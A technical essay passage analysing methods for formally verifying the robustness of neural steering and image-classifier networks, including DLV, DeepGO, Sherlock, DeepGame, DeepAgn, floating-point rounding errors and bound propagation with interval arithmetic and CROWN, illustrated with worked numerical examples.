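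Huang and colleagues justify searching a grid by noting that pixels are discrete, and they write that minimality holds in discretised settings. This is right for one-unit steps in the input layer. But the justification doesn't apply to any of the searches for which they report an image as "safe", because those all started in a hidden layer and used steps of 1.0, which have no connection to the camera's units.

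The activations that 8-bit images can produce are also finite in number, but they do not form a regular grid. A neuron that computes 0.31a − 0.17b from two pixel values a and b has up to 65,536 possible values, with uneven gaps between them. A neuron in the first layer of NVIDIA's design takes 75 input values, which allow about 10^180 combinations. The weights also determine which values can occur together in different neurons. Listing the possible activations exactly would require listing the images, so searching the hidden layer instead would save no work. A coarser grid in a hidden layer needs another argument, such as the K·r term, to cover the points between grid points.

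### Features that pass separately and fail together

DLV divides the selected neurons into small groups, called features, and searches them one at a time. Suppose that changing either of two features can shift the steering angle by up to 0.5 degrees to the right. With a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, both pass. But if their effects add up, changing both can shift the angle by 1.0 degree, and the network fails.

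A finer grid within each feature would not help. If the two features are brightness and contrast from the earlier example, changing only one at a time checks a cross of 21 points instead of the full grid of 121. The corner of the region, where both settings have changed by 0.1, is 0.1 from the nearest point on the cross, however fine the spacing. So r in the inequality is 0.1, K·r is 1.5 degrees, and no result on the cross can prove safety at a tolerance of 0.84.

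DLV's definitions contain the same gap. In Definition 8 of their paper, Huang and colleagues define the region as the product of its features, so it includes every combination of their values. But DLV checks only that each feature is safe on its own and that one chosen point from each feature has the original class. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the features are independent.

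For a steering angle, independence most naturally means that the features' effects add up. This is exactly true wherever no ReLU neuron switches on or off, because the network is linear there. But if the effects add up, checking each feature separately is the wrong test, because small shifts can combine into a large one. The digit experiments used 150 neurons in 30 groups. If 30 features each shift the angle by 0.84 degrees in the same direction, the total shift is 25.2 degrees. For a classifier, one could argue that a single feature usually decides the label, but that argument doesn't apply when the output is a sum of the features' effects.

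Adding up the separate results doesn't give a proof either. Let two features have values a and b between 0 and 1, both starting at 0, and let the steering angle be 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) degrees. Changing either feature alone leaves the angle at zero, so the separate deviations add up to zero, but changing both fully gives 2 degrees. A valid sum has to be

|f(a, b) − f(0, 0)| ≤ |f(a, b) − f(0, b)| + |f(0, b) − f(0, 0)|.

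The first term on the right is the effect of a after b has changed. Bounding it requires the largest effect of a for every value of b, not just the original.

DLV's single-path search can still find some joint failures because it keeps some changes as it moves from feature to feature. For example, it would find the failure at 1.0 degree if it kept the 0.5-degree shift from one feature while searching the other, but it would miss that failure if it kept a shift to the left instead. Neither the DLV paper nor the SDLV paper reports testing whether the features are independent.

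### A box that contains only the original image

Searching every combination in a hidden layer proves nothing about images unless the box searched contains the activations that those images produce. DLV's covering condition is supposed to ensure this.

Suppose a pixel p has the value 0.5 and may vary from 0.4 to 0.6. It feeds two neurons, v = 2p and w = 3p, so the original activation is (1.0, 1.5). DLV selects at most one neuron in the next layer for each neuron it selected earlier. Suppose it selects w, which may then vary from 1.2 to 1.8 while v stays at 1.0. Only p = 0.5 gives v = 1.0, so the original is the only image whose activation lies in this region.

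If the solver has to match both neurons, it finds no image for any other grid point, so DLV discards all those points. The search then returns "safe", even if the network outputs a swerve at p = 0.4.

This box fails the covering condition in Definition 6 of the DLV paper, which requires it to contain the activations for every p from 0.4 to 0.6. It contains them for only one value of p. So the definition is sound, and the problem is how DLV constructs the box. DLV can keep enlarging the box to try to meet the condition, but it changes only the spans and step counts of the selected neurons. However wide the range for w becomes, v stays at 1.0, so the condition never holds. Huang and colleagues justify the construction by noting that a suitable region "always exists", which is true here if every neuron may vary, not just the selected ones.

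Their formula for the region lists ranges only for the selected neurons, so it could also mean that the others are free to take any value. Their two-dimensional example makes sense only on this reading, because they write the region with two of the 20 neurons and report that it meets the condition. In the pixel example, the range from 1.2 to 1.8 for w would then be enough.

But if the other neurons are free, a grid point no longer determines the steering angle. The two-dimensional example avoids this problem because two neurons are enough to determine two inputs. For a digit with 784 pixels, fixing 150 neurons leaves at least 634 independent ways to change the image. For SDLV's road images, which have 97,200 values, fixing 300 neurons leaves at least 96,900. DLV tries only one image for each grid point, and other images that match the same point could give quite different angles. So either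 the box misses nearly all the images, or the grid does not cover the box.

The mismatch is large in a convolutional network. The first layer of NVIDIA's design uses a 5×5 window that moves two pixels at a time, so four to nine window positions cover each pixel that isn't near an edge. With 24 kernels, each of that pixel's colour values feeds between 96 and 216 neurons, and DLV's rule would select one of them.

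The inequality suggests a repair. Let every neuron in the layer vary as far as the permitted images can move it, but keep searching only the selected ones. If the unselected neurons can drift by up to q from their original values, then every activation is within

r = max(s/2, q)

of a grid point by L-infinity, where s is the step size. With steps of 0.02, a drift of 0.03 and K = 15, r is 0.03 and the limit at the grid points falls from 0.69 to 0.39 degrees. K now has to allow for changes in every neuron in the layer, and someone has to calculate q with a method that never underestimates it. The result would be a proof about images.

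None of the published "safe" verdicts for images has this link. The searches behind them started in a hidden layer and specified no region in the input layer, so the covering condition had no set of images to cover. Wu and colleagues state that the regions from the second layer onwards satisfy the definition, but this can only connect those layers to a box in the first layer.

### Moves that miss their target and points without an image

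DLV also relaxes the link between one layer's grid and the next. The activation that an earlier manipulation produces only has to lie in the rectangle of the last step in layer k, and the two ends of that step are at most ε apart.

We can calculate how many degrees of the tolerance this uses up. A point in such a rectangle is never more than ε/√2, or about 0.71ε, from the nearer end. Suppose the search in layer k checks both ends, and let K be the L2 Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network. If the deviations at both ends are at most t − 0.71·K·ε, the earlier manipulation stays within tolerance. For all their image classifiers, Huang and colleagues set ε to 1.0, the same as the step size in the starting layer. Even if K were only 1 degree per unit, this would use up 0.71 of the 0.84 degrees. When an earlier ladder has several moves, each may start from a slightly wrong place, and the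 errors can accumulate.

However, refinement between layers is mostly unnecessary when K is known, because the proof is complete once one layer meets the covering condition and its grid points satisfy D ≤ t − K·r. Searching further layers may still help find counterexamples.

Discarding grid points that have no corresponding image causes a different problem, because each point that DLV discards leaves a hole in the grid. Suppose that the 0.02 grid from the first example lies in a hidden layer and that the search discards one of its interior points. The nearest remaining grid point is 0.02 away, so r doubles, and the limit falls from 0.69 to 0.54 degrees. The deviation of 0.60 degrees is now above the limit, so the search no longer proves that there is no counterexample. In a wide layer, most grid points have no exact image, so the search may discard more points than it keeps.

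DLV could avoid this by running the remaining layers directly on each grid point, since those layers accept any list of numbers, whether or not an image could have produced it. Every grid point would then have an angle, and r would stay at 0.01. This could cause false alarms, because a point that no image can produce might exceed the limit and block the proof. The solver could then look for images only at the points that failed, which would eliminate most of the solver's work.

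SDLV cannot do this with its current test, because the test needs an image to count the active neurons in earlier layers. The angle limits alone do not require an image.

### Rounding in the deployed network

All these arguments treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers usually run it in float32, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and they round after every operation. The result can depend on the order of the additions, so two programs with the same weights can output slightly different angles.

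Rounding can also destroy properties that clearly hold in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). The exact function never decreases as x increases, but the float32 version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

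A deployed network has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters in practice, using a classifier certification program that Tobler and colleagues had developed and formally verified. The program calculates in exact fractions and certifies an image if the winning class leads every other by more than a Lipschitz constant times the permitted distance.

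Murray found pairs of inputs that broke these certificates in all three classifiers he tried, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the distances where people normally use the certificates, he searched for 8-bit images that would break them and found none. The rounding errors were far smaller than the margin by which most images passed.

Murray then altered the weights of a classifier of handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, he found another 8-bit image within the certified distance that the network put in a different class. The same change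 invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a classifier of small colour photographs. Both counts are minimums because the search was not exhaustive.

Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately, and it carries over to steering. Let f̂ be the deployed network and f the exact one, and suppose that their angles never differ by more than E anywhere in the region. For a point y and a nearby grid point g,

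|f̂(y) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f̂(y) − f(y)| + |f(y) − f(g)| + |f(g) − f̂(g)| + |f̂(g) − f̂(x)|.

The first and third terms are at most E and the second is at most K·r. The last is at most D, if D now stands for the largest deviation that the deployed network shows on the grid. The condition becomes

D ≤ t − K·r − 2E.

In the brightness and contrast example, finding a largest deviation of 0.60 degrees still proves that no counterexample exists, as long as E is at most 0.045 degrees.

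To find such a bound for a classifier, Murray tracks the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by a limited factor and adds a new rounding error. Before each step, he checks that no value in the layer can exceed the largest number the format can hold. In float32, Murray lost few certificates this way, except for the colour photographs. In float16, which keeps only about three decimal digits, the bounds become useless for a layer with 2,048 inputs or more. This matters because some specialised chips work best with these shorter formats.

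His experiments cover fully connected classifiers, and his theory excludes activation functions such as tanh, whose computation itself involves rounding. The theory presumably also excludes the inverse tangent at the end of SDLV's steering network. Nobody appears to have published a value of E for a steering network.

Another approach is to verify the program that implements the network instead of the mathematical function. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs containing parts of networks or whole ones. Each program came with a requirement that certain inputs always lead to permitted outputs, and a steering tolerance has the same form. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, fewer than the 250,000 in NVIDIA's network, and the tools could not reliably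 check more than one layer at a time. Specialised verifiers handle larger networks, but Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, see a significant gap between their soundness in theory and in their implementations.

DLV uses both kinds of arithmetic. Its solver checks covering and refinement with real numbers, but DLV gets the class of each grid point by running the network on an image. Rounding is therefore fairly unlikely to invalidate a counterexample, provided that someone reruns it in the car's own software. The solver can also return pixel values that no 8-bit camera could record, so these need rounding to whole units before that rerun. The 51 brightness shifts need no value for E if the deployed program itself processes them, because those runs check each shift directly.

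Rounding is probably the least serious of DLV's problems for an ordinary float32 network. Murray had to use tiny distances or sabotaged weights to make it matter, whereas DLV can miss a counterexample in any network by not selecting a neuron or not testing a combination of features. Rounding is a greater concern for a manufacturer that buys its network from someone else or runs it in a shorter number format.

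### What each verdict establishes

When a DLV or SDLV search reaches the maximum number of neurons without finding a counterexample, Huang and colleagues call the result "safe" in their examples and "failure" in their comparison with the attacks, as do Wu and colleagues. "Failure" is more accurate for most of these searches, since it describes an attack that didn't succeed.

| Verdict | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
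|---|---|---|
| DLV: counterexample inside a stated region of images | The network is unsafe there | Whether a person would still give the image its original class |
| DLV: counterexample from a hidden layer, with no such region | Some image gets a different class | Whether that image is close to the original |
| DLV: "safe" or "failure" in one layer | The search found no change of class at the points it checked | Points between or missing from the grid, joint changes to features, and unselected neurons |
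| DLV: "safe" in every layer | The same, for each layer's grid | Whether any of the boxes covers the images around the original |
| SDLV: counterexample that breaks an angle limit | The angle is too far from the human driver's | Whether it was already too far off for the original image |
| SDLV: counterexample that only changes neuron coverage | A different number of neurons is active | Whether the steering is unsafe |
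| SDLV: "safe" or "failure" | Every angle checked was within both limits, with equal coverage | The same gaps as for DLV |

The original paper's wording makes the "safe" verdicts sound stronger than this. Huang and colleagues call their propagation "complete" if the manipulations are minimal, evidently meaning that the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists. For a verifier, that property is soundness. A few lines later, they claim that their framework can guarantee to find any misclassification that exists, but they don't mention the minimality condition.

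## Computing the range of steering angles with a Lipschitz constant

A fixed grid evaluates the network as densely where the steering angle barely changes as where it comes close to the tolerance. DeepGO, a tool by Ruan and colleagues (2018), reduces this waste. After each evaluation, it uses a Lipschitz constant K to work out where the output could still be most extreme, and evaluates the network there next. It returns the lowest and highest values that the output can take in the region, to within a chosen error.

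DeepGO accepts any function of the network's outputs that has a Lipschitz constant. For a classifier, the function is the highest score among the other classes minus the original class's score, which must stay below zero. For a steering network, the function can be the angle itself, because local robustness depends only on the lowest and highest angles. TaxiNet's steering command, which combines two outputs, would also work.

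### One disturbance

Let s be the strength of a disturbance such as haze, from 0 for the original image to 1 for the strongest haze allowed. Suppose the network outputs a steering angle of 0 degrees at s = 0 and 0.6 degrees at s = 1, and the Lipschitz constant K is 4 degrees per unit of s. How large can the angle get for s between 0 and 1?

Starting from an evaluated point, the angle can rise by at most K times the distance. A line with slope K going up from the left end and another going up from the right end therefore form a roof that the angle cannot cross. For neighbouring evaluated points a and b, the lines meet at a peak with

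position (a + b)/2 + (f(b) − f(a))/(2K) and

height (f(a) + f(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2.

In the example, the peak is at 0.5 + 0.6/8 = 0.575, with a height of 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 degrees. With more evaluated points, the roof becomes a row of peaks. DeepGO always evaluates the network at the highest peak. This replaces the peak with two lower ones, both at a height halfway between the old peak and the angle the network outputs there.

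Here are three iterations, with made-up angles for the network:

| Evaluated at | Angle | New peaks | Highest remaining peak | Largest angle found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 0.6° | 2.3° at 0.575 | 2.3° | 0.6° |
| 0.575 | 0.5° | 1.4° at 0.35 and 0.80 | 1.4° | 0.6° |
| 0.35 | 0.4° | 0.9° at 0.225 and 0.475 | 1.4° | 0.6° |
| 0.80 | 0.7° | 1.05° at 0.7125 and 0.8875 | 1.05° | 0.7° |

The largest angle must now be between 0.7 and 1.05 degrees. DeepGO stops when the gap between these bounds is no larger than an error ε that the user sets. The highest peak never rises and the largest angle found never falls, so an interrupted search still gives a valid range. DeepGO finds the lowest angle the same way, with the signs reversed.

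Checking a tolerance can take less work than finding the range. The search can stop as soon as the highest peak is within the tolerance, which proves the network safe, or an evaluated angle exceeds the tolerance, which gives a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, four peaks in the example are still too high. If the angles there are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45 degrees, all the remaining peaks are at most 0.825 degrees, so nine evaluations are enough to prove the network safe. A fixed grid with the same largest angle of 0.7 degrees would need 16 points.

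The difference is greater for a network whose steering angle barely changes. If the angle is zero for every s, five evaluations are enough to prove that it stays within 0.84 degrees, but finding its maximum to within 0.01 degrees takes 257.

### Several disturbances

With two disturbances, such as brightness and contrast, DeepGO nests one search inside another. For each brightness b, let g(b) be the largest angle that any permitted contrast can produce. The outer search uses the sawtooth method to maximize g. To compute g(b), it fixes the brightness at b and runs an inner search over the contrast. The same K works for both searches, because a change in brightness cannot move the largest angle by more than it moves the angle at some contrast.

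Each added disturbance multiplies the number of evaluations. If each search takes nine evaluations, two disturbances take 81 and three take 729. Ruan and colleagues reduce this number with an adaptive version that compares all the unfinished searches and continues the most promising one, rather than finishing each inner search before moving on.

An inner search stops with a small gap, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values. Ruan and colleagues prove that these errors add up instead of multiplying. If the inner searches are accurate to 0.05 degrees, the true maximum is at most 0.05 degrees above the outer search's highest peak. A verifier has to subtract that 0.05 degrees from the tolerance too.

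### Finding a safe value of K

Setting K too large makes the search waste evaluations on peaks in the upper bound that the angle could never reach. But if K is too small, the true angle can exceed that bound, and a "safe" result may be wrong.

The simplest safe way to bound the network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply one factor per layer. In L-infinity distance, a layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any of its neurons. ReLU doesn't increase the product, because it never moves two values further apart. Ruan and colleagues show that layers with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent functions also have such factors. DeepGO can therefore handle smooth layers that many solvers cannot, including the inverse tangent, whose slope never exceeds 1, at the end of SDLV's steering network.

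The product is often much too large. In the toy network from the first section, every weight in the first layer is 1 and the output weights are 500, −1000 and 500. The factors are 1 and 2,000, so the product is 2,000, although the steepest slope is 500. The method adds the three neurons' effects as if they all had the same sign. If it overestimated every layer of a nine-layer network by a factor of two, K would be 512 times too large. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), products of this kind are still arguably the most popular bounds for large networks. The paper offers tighter closed-form bounds and notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case.

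DeepGO also has a shortcut that needs no weights. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points so far and multiplies it by a number η greater than 1:

K = η · max |f(yⱼ) − f(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|.

In the haze example, the slope between the first two points is 0.6. With η = 1.5, the estimated K would be 0.9, and the only peak would be 0.75 degrees high. After two evaluations, the search would report that the network is safe at a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, even though a network whose true constant is 4 could reach 2.3 degrees between those points. The estimate is even worse for the toy network, whose angle is zero at both ends of the region. The estimated K is therefore zero, and the search ends without finding the 5-degree spike.

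Ruan and colleagues argue that the shortcut doesn't affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the evaluated points fill the region. This argument applies only in the limit, but every real search stops after finitely many steps. It may fail even in the limit, because the points need not fill the region. The sawtooth method saves work by never returning to stretches where the roof is lower than the best value found. If an early K was too small, the search may permanently rule out the stretch that contains the spike.

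Other estimates from samples have the same weakness. CLEVER, for example, measures slopes at many points and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), an overview, describes its estimates as often tight but warns that they are not formal certificates. It recommends two other methods for stronger guarantees:

- LipSDP finds an upper bound by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices.
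- LipMIP computes the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, using an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Both are far more expensive than multiplying layer factors.

A local constant, valid only in the region of interest, can be much smaller than a global one. Between x = 0.4 and x = 0.53, all three neurons of the toy network output zero, so the local constant is zero while the global one is 500. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the local constant by working out how steep each neuron's function can be within the region and passing the result to the next layer. They solve one small problem per layer instead of one huge matrix problem, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. The method gives a proven upper bound on the local constant in L2 distance. For very small regions, this bound comes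 close to the exact slope at the centre.

A proof about steering needs this kind of K. But Xu and Sivaranjani formulate their method for ordinary feedforward networks, with a full weight matrix for each layer. For the first convolutional layer of SDLV's network, that matrix would have about 18 billion entries (97,200 inputs times 186,912 neuron values), nearly all of them zero. Someone would have to adapt the method to exploit this sparsity before it could give a constant for the whole network.

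### Sherlock's exact solver

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes Sherlock, a tool that computes the same kind of range without a Lipschitz constant. Sherlock handles only ReLU networks and alternates between a fast local search and a slow exact one.

The local search follows the gradient to increase the network's output. Each input lies in a region where no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear there. Sherlock uses a linear program to find the point in that region with the highest output, moves to it, and repeats until the output stops rising. Let u be the final output.

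Sherlock then uses an exact solver to check whether any input gives an output of at least u + δ, where δ is a small step, 0.001 in the experiments. If the solver finds such an input, the local search restarts from it. If none exists, u + δ is a proven upper bound, and the true maximum is within δ of it. Because u rises by at least δ each time, the process must end.

The question to the solver is a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear constraints in which some variables can only be whole numbers. For each neuron with weighted sum v and output z, Sherlock adds a variable q that is either 0 or 1, and requires

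z ≥ v, z ≤ v + M·q, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ M·(1 − q),

where M is a very large number. If q = 0, these constraints force z to equal v. If q = 1, they force z to be zero. The solver therefore has to choose, for every neuron, whether it is on or off.

On the toy network, a local search from x = 0.5 would stop immediately, because the angle is flat there. The solver would then find an input with an angle of at least 0.001 degrees, such as x = 0.545, where the angle is 2.5 degrees. A local search from there would climb to 5 degrees at x = 0.55, and the solver would confirm that no input reaches 5.001 degrees. The exact solver is guaranteed to find this spike, which DeepGO missed when it used an estimated K.

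The number of neurons limits Sherlock. Dutta and colleagues tested it on random networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons. Sherlock finished 99 out of 100 within 20 minutes each when 5% of the weights were non-zero, but finished none when half were non-zero. It did better on a trained controller with three inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. It found that the control signal always lies between −2.68772 and 3.00263, which is the type of result a steering network needs.

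Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, reduce the number of neurons by merging groups within a layer and replacing their weights with intervals wide enough to cover every original weight. They multiply each interval by the number of neurons merged at its source, because without this factor the smaller network can miss outputs that the original produces. The resulting range always contains the true one, but it widens as more neurons are merged, and its width also depends on which neurons are merged. *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024) instead uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. This search only evaluates individual points, so without a further argument it can underestimate the range.

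### How DeepGO compares

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Sherlock and with Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. The six test networks each have two inputs and one output:

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | over 1 hour | 6.8 s |
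| 1 × 500 (different function) | 7.6 s | over 1 hour | 5.3 s |
| 1 × 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | over 1 hour | 1.8 s |
| 6 × 250 | 9 min 48 s | over 1 hour | 15.1 s |

On average, DeepGO was 36 times faster than Sherlock, almost entirely because of the last two networks. On the other four, it was about twice as fast.

The times are not directly comparable. Ruan and colleagues copied the other tools' times from the Sherlock paper and trained their own networks on the same functions. They let the inputs range from 0 to 10, while Dutta and colleagues used −1 to 1. They say Sherlock ran on a 23-core workstation, more powerful than their own laptop, but Dutta and colleagues report that these particular times came from a three-core MacBook with 8 gigabytes of memory. Sherlock also computed the range to within 0.001, while Ruan and colleagues give 0.01 as the error for the earlier experiments, a figure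 that Dutta and colleagues used only for Reluplex. These discrepancies make the smaller differences in time unreliable, but they don't explain away the 265-fold difference on the network with 1,000 neurons.

The choice of K matters more. In describing their experiments, Ruan and colleagues do not give K's value or say whether they calculated it from the weights or estimated it from slopes. If they estimated it, DeepGO's times are for a search that could have missed part of the output range, whereas Sherlock's times are for a proof.

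Ruan and colleagues also tested seven classifiers of handwritten digits, with up to 19 layers. For each of 20 images, they let the eight pixels in a chosen patch take any value from black to white. In one case, the network's confidence that the digit was a zero never fell below 74.36%, so it always classified the image as a zero. In another, confidence in the correct digit could fall to 1.8%. At nine evaluations per pixel, a full nested search over eight pixels would run the network 43 million times. They did 560 such analyses on a laptop, so most of their searches must have needed far fewer runs.

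Sherlock could vary many more pixels at once. Dutta and colleagues varied a block of 50 pixels in an image of a five and showed that the score for five stayed above 9.6, while no other digit's score exceeded 5.71. DeepGO can examine a large steering network if only a few numbers vary, such as brightness, contrast and fog density. Sherlock can vary more inputs, but only in a network much smaller than NVIDIA's.

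### What DeepGO's complexity proof shows

Ruan and colleagues claim that their problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that have to change, rather than the number of hidden neurons. This is roughly right for the practical method, because the number of evaluations depends on K and on how many inputs vary, while the size of the network directly affects only the time each evaluation takes. But if K is computed by multiplying a factor for each layer, it tends to grow with depth, so deeper networks tend to need more evaluations.

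To prove that the problem is hard, Ruan and colleagues translate logical formulas into networks and treat every negative number as "false". Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the proof is flawed because this encoding fails when numbers are added. Both −3 and −1 count as "false", but adding 2 to them gives −1 and 1. Sälzer and Lange still accept that the problem is NP-complete, and they prove it for ReLU networks by repairing a different construction.

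The other half of the proof is also doubtful. It relies on guessing which inputs have to change and in what order, then optimising them one after another. In the earlier example of an angle equal to 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) degrees, where changing either input alone has no effect, a single pass can miss the maximum whichever input comes first. The nested search finds it by repeating the inner search for each value of the outer input, but this repetition makes it slow.

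### Searching for the nearest counterexample

DeepGame, the two-player search mentioned earlier, uses Lipschitz constants to narrow down the maximum safe radius from above and below, rather than to compute the range of outputs in a fixed region. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* defines this radius as the distance from the original image to the nearest counterexample.

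The upper bound is the distance to the nearest counterexample that Monte Carlo tree search has found so far. For the lower bound, DeepGame uses A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising paths first, based on an estimate of the remaining distance. If the estimate is never too high, A* cannot miss a closer counterexample on the grid. Both bounds improve over time and eventually meet at the distance to the nearest counterexample on the grid.

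A counterexample between grid points could still be closer. With n pixel values and a grid spacing of τ, every image is within

r = ½ · (n·τᵏ)^(1/k)

of a grid point in Lk distance, or τ/2 in L-infinity distance. Suppose that, at every grid image the network classifies correctly, the winning class leads each rival by at least r times the sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants. The lead then cannot disappear before the next grid point takes over, and the true safe radius is at most r smaller than the one on the grid. For a steering network, the margin would be the tolerance minus the deviation, which leads back to the fixed-grid inequality.

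For SDLV's road images, with 97,200 values and steps of one pixel unit, r is about 0.61 in L2 distance. This is a large error, since the DeepGame paper shows a traffic sign whose classification changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" at an L2 distance of 0.88.

In practice, the user picks τ directly. The paper assumes that a suitable Lipschitz constant exists but acknowledges that a tight one is hard to estimate. For the earlier version of the method, Wicker and colleagues suggest either estimating the constant from training and test images or computing it with guarantees. If τ is arbitrary, DeepGame has the same limitation as DLV when DLV's manipulations may not be minimal.

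The game also has a competitive version, which measures how robust the individual features are. In this version, the first player chooses features that make a counterexample as hard to reach as possible. The paper's example is a photograph divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. Changing two pixels in different features is enough to change the class, but within a single feature it takes at least three, and five in the grass. Checking the features separately would therefore overestimate the safe radius, which is the weakness of DLV's feature-by-feature search.

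### Treating the network as a black box

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends DeepGO's method in a tool called DeepAgn, which needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. The paper also proves that recurrent networks, which process a sequence and carry values forward from one element to the next, are Lipschitz continuous for bounded inputs. The proof unrolls the loop into an ordinary network with one stage per element. A steering network that takes in successive video frames could be recurrent.

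DeepAgn uses the same sawtooth and nested searches to find the output range, then repeats them for larger and smaller regions to find the maximum safe radius. Zhang and colleagues compared it with POPQORN, which bounds the outputs of recurrent networks from their weights. On one network that reads handwritten digits, the average safe radius was 0.52 with DeepAgn and 0.02 with POPQORN, while an attack found counterexamples at an average radius of 0.84. The gap between DeepAgn and POPQORN is less impressive if DeepAgn varied only a few pixels in this comparison, as it did in other experiments, because changing fewer pixels allows a larger safe radius. DeepAgn was much slower on simple recurrent networks, taking minutes where POPQORN took seconds, but their times were similar on more complex ones.

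In two case studies, Zhang and colleagues applied DeepAgn to networks that other tools could not handle well. One network classified one-second recordings with 8,000 values each, and they varied seven of those values. The other read words from scanned documents, and they varied six pixels. They report that the time DeepAgn takes grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

In a test with different values of K, DeepAgn reported a false safe radius when K was 0.1. When K was 1 or more, the radius was correct, but larger values took longer. The test confirms that estimating K from observed slopes, which is also DeepAgn's standard method, can give a false result if the estimate is too low.

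No black-box method can avoid this problem through evaluations alone. However many inputs someone has tested, another network could produce the same steering angles on all of them and still have a spike between two of them. Ruling out such a spike requires the network's weights. A manufacturer that has the weights could calculate a certified K and give it to an outside tester, who could then use DeepAgn to prove a bound on the steering angle without seeing the weights.

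## Propagating bounds through the layers instead of searching points

Bound propagation also uses the network's weights, but it needs no Lipschitz constant. It starts with the whole region and computes the range of values each first-layer neuron can take. It then uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer, and so on to the output. The result is an interval that contains every steering angle the network can output for inputs in the region. If that interval fits within the tolerance, the network is safe everywhere in the region.

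This method also works layer by layer, but it avoids DLV's problem with the covering condition. It computes a range for every neuron in a layer from the ranges in the layer before, so the ranges contain the activations of every permitted image.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a lowest and a highest value. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a tiny network that steers a drone away from an intruder. The inputs are the intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One ReLU neuron computes 2x + 3y and another computes x + y. The steering angle is the first output minus the second, and it must not exceed 20.

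- 2x + 3y lies between 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and 2·6 + 3·5 = 27.
- x + y lies between 4 + 1 = 5 and 6 + 5 = 11.
- Both sums are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
- The difference lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22.

The interval reaches 22, so it doesn't prove that the network is safe. But no input produces an angle of 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in one neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs, which Wang and colleagues call the dependency problem.

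Their tool, ReluVal, keeps the formulas for as long as it can. The difference is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, whose exact range is 6 to 16, and this proves the network safe.

The formulas stay this simple only if each ReLU neuron stays on or stays off across the whole region. If a neuron's weighted sum can be positive for some inputs and negative for others, ReluVal replaces that neuron's formulas with plain numbers, which no longer show how the neuron depends on the inputs.

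### CROWN's straight lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a better way to treat neurons that can switch. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so the bounds remain linear formulas in the inputs.

Let s be the strength of haze in front of a car, from 0 to 1, and suppose the network steers at

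f(s) = ReLU(3s − 1) − ReLU(2s) degrees.

The true angle is 0 in clear air, falls to −0.67 degrees at s = 1/3, and returns to 0 in the thickest haze, so the network is safe with a tolerance of 0.84 degrees. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range from 0 to 2, so the interval for the angle runs from −2 to 2. ReluVal's formulas give the same interval because the neuron that computes ReLU(3s − 1) can switch between inactive and active.

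CROWN needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on that neuron's weighted sum z = 3s − 1, which here are −1 and 2. It then uses these two lines:

- The upper line is u/(u − l) · (z − l), which joins the ends of the ReLU curve. Here it is (2/3)(z + 1) = 2s.
- The lower line is a·z, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the curve. Here a = 1, so the line is 3s − 1.

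The other neuron always outputs 2s. The angle is therefore at most 2s − 2s = 0 and at least (3s − 1) − 2s = s − 1, which is never below −1. CROWN has narrowed the interval from [−2, 2] to [−1, 0], and the upper bound is now exact.

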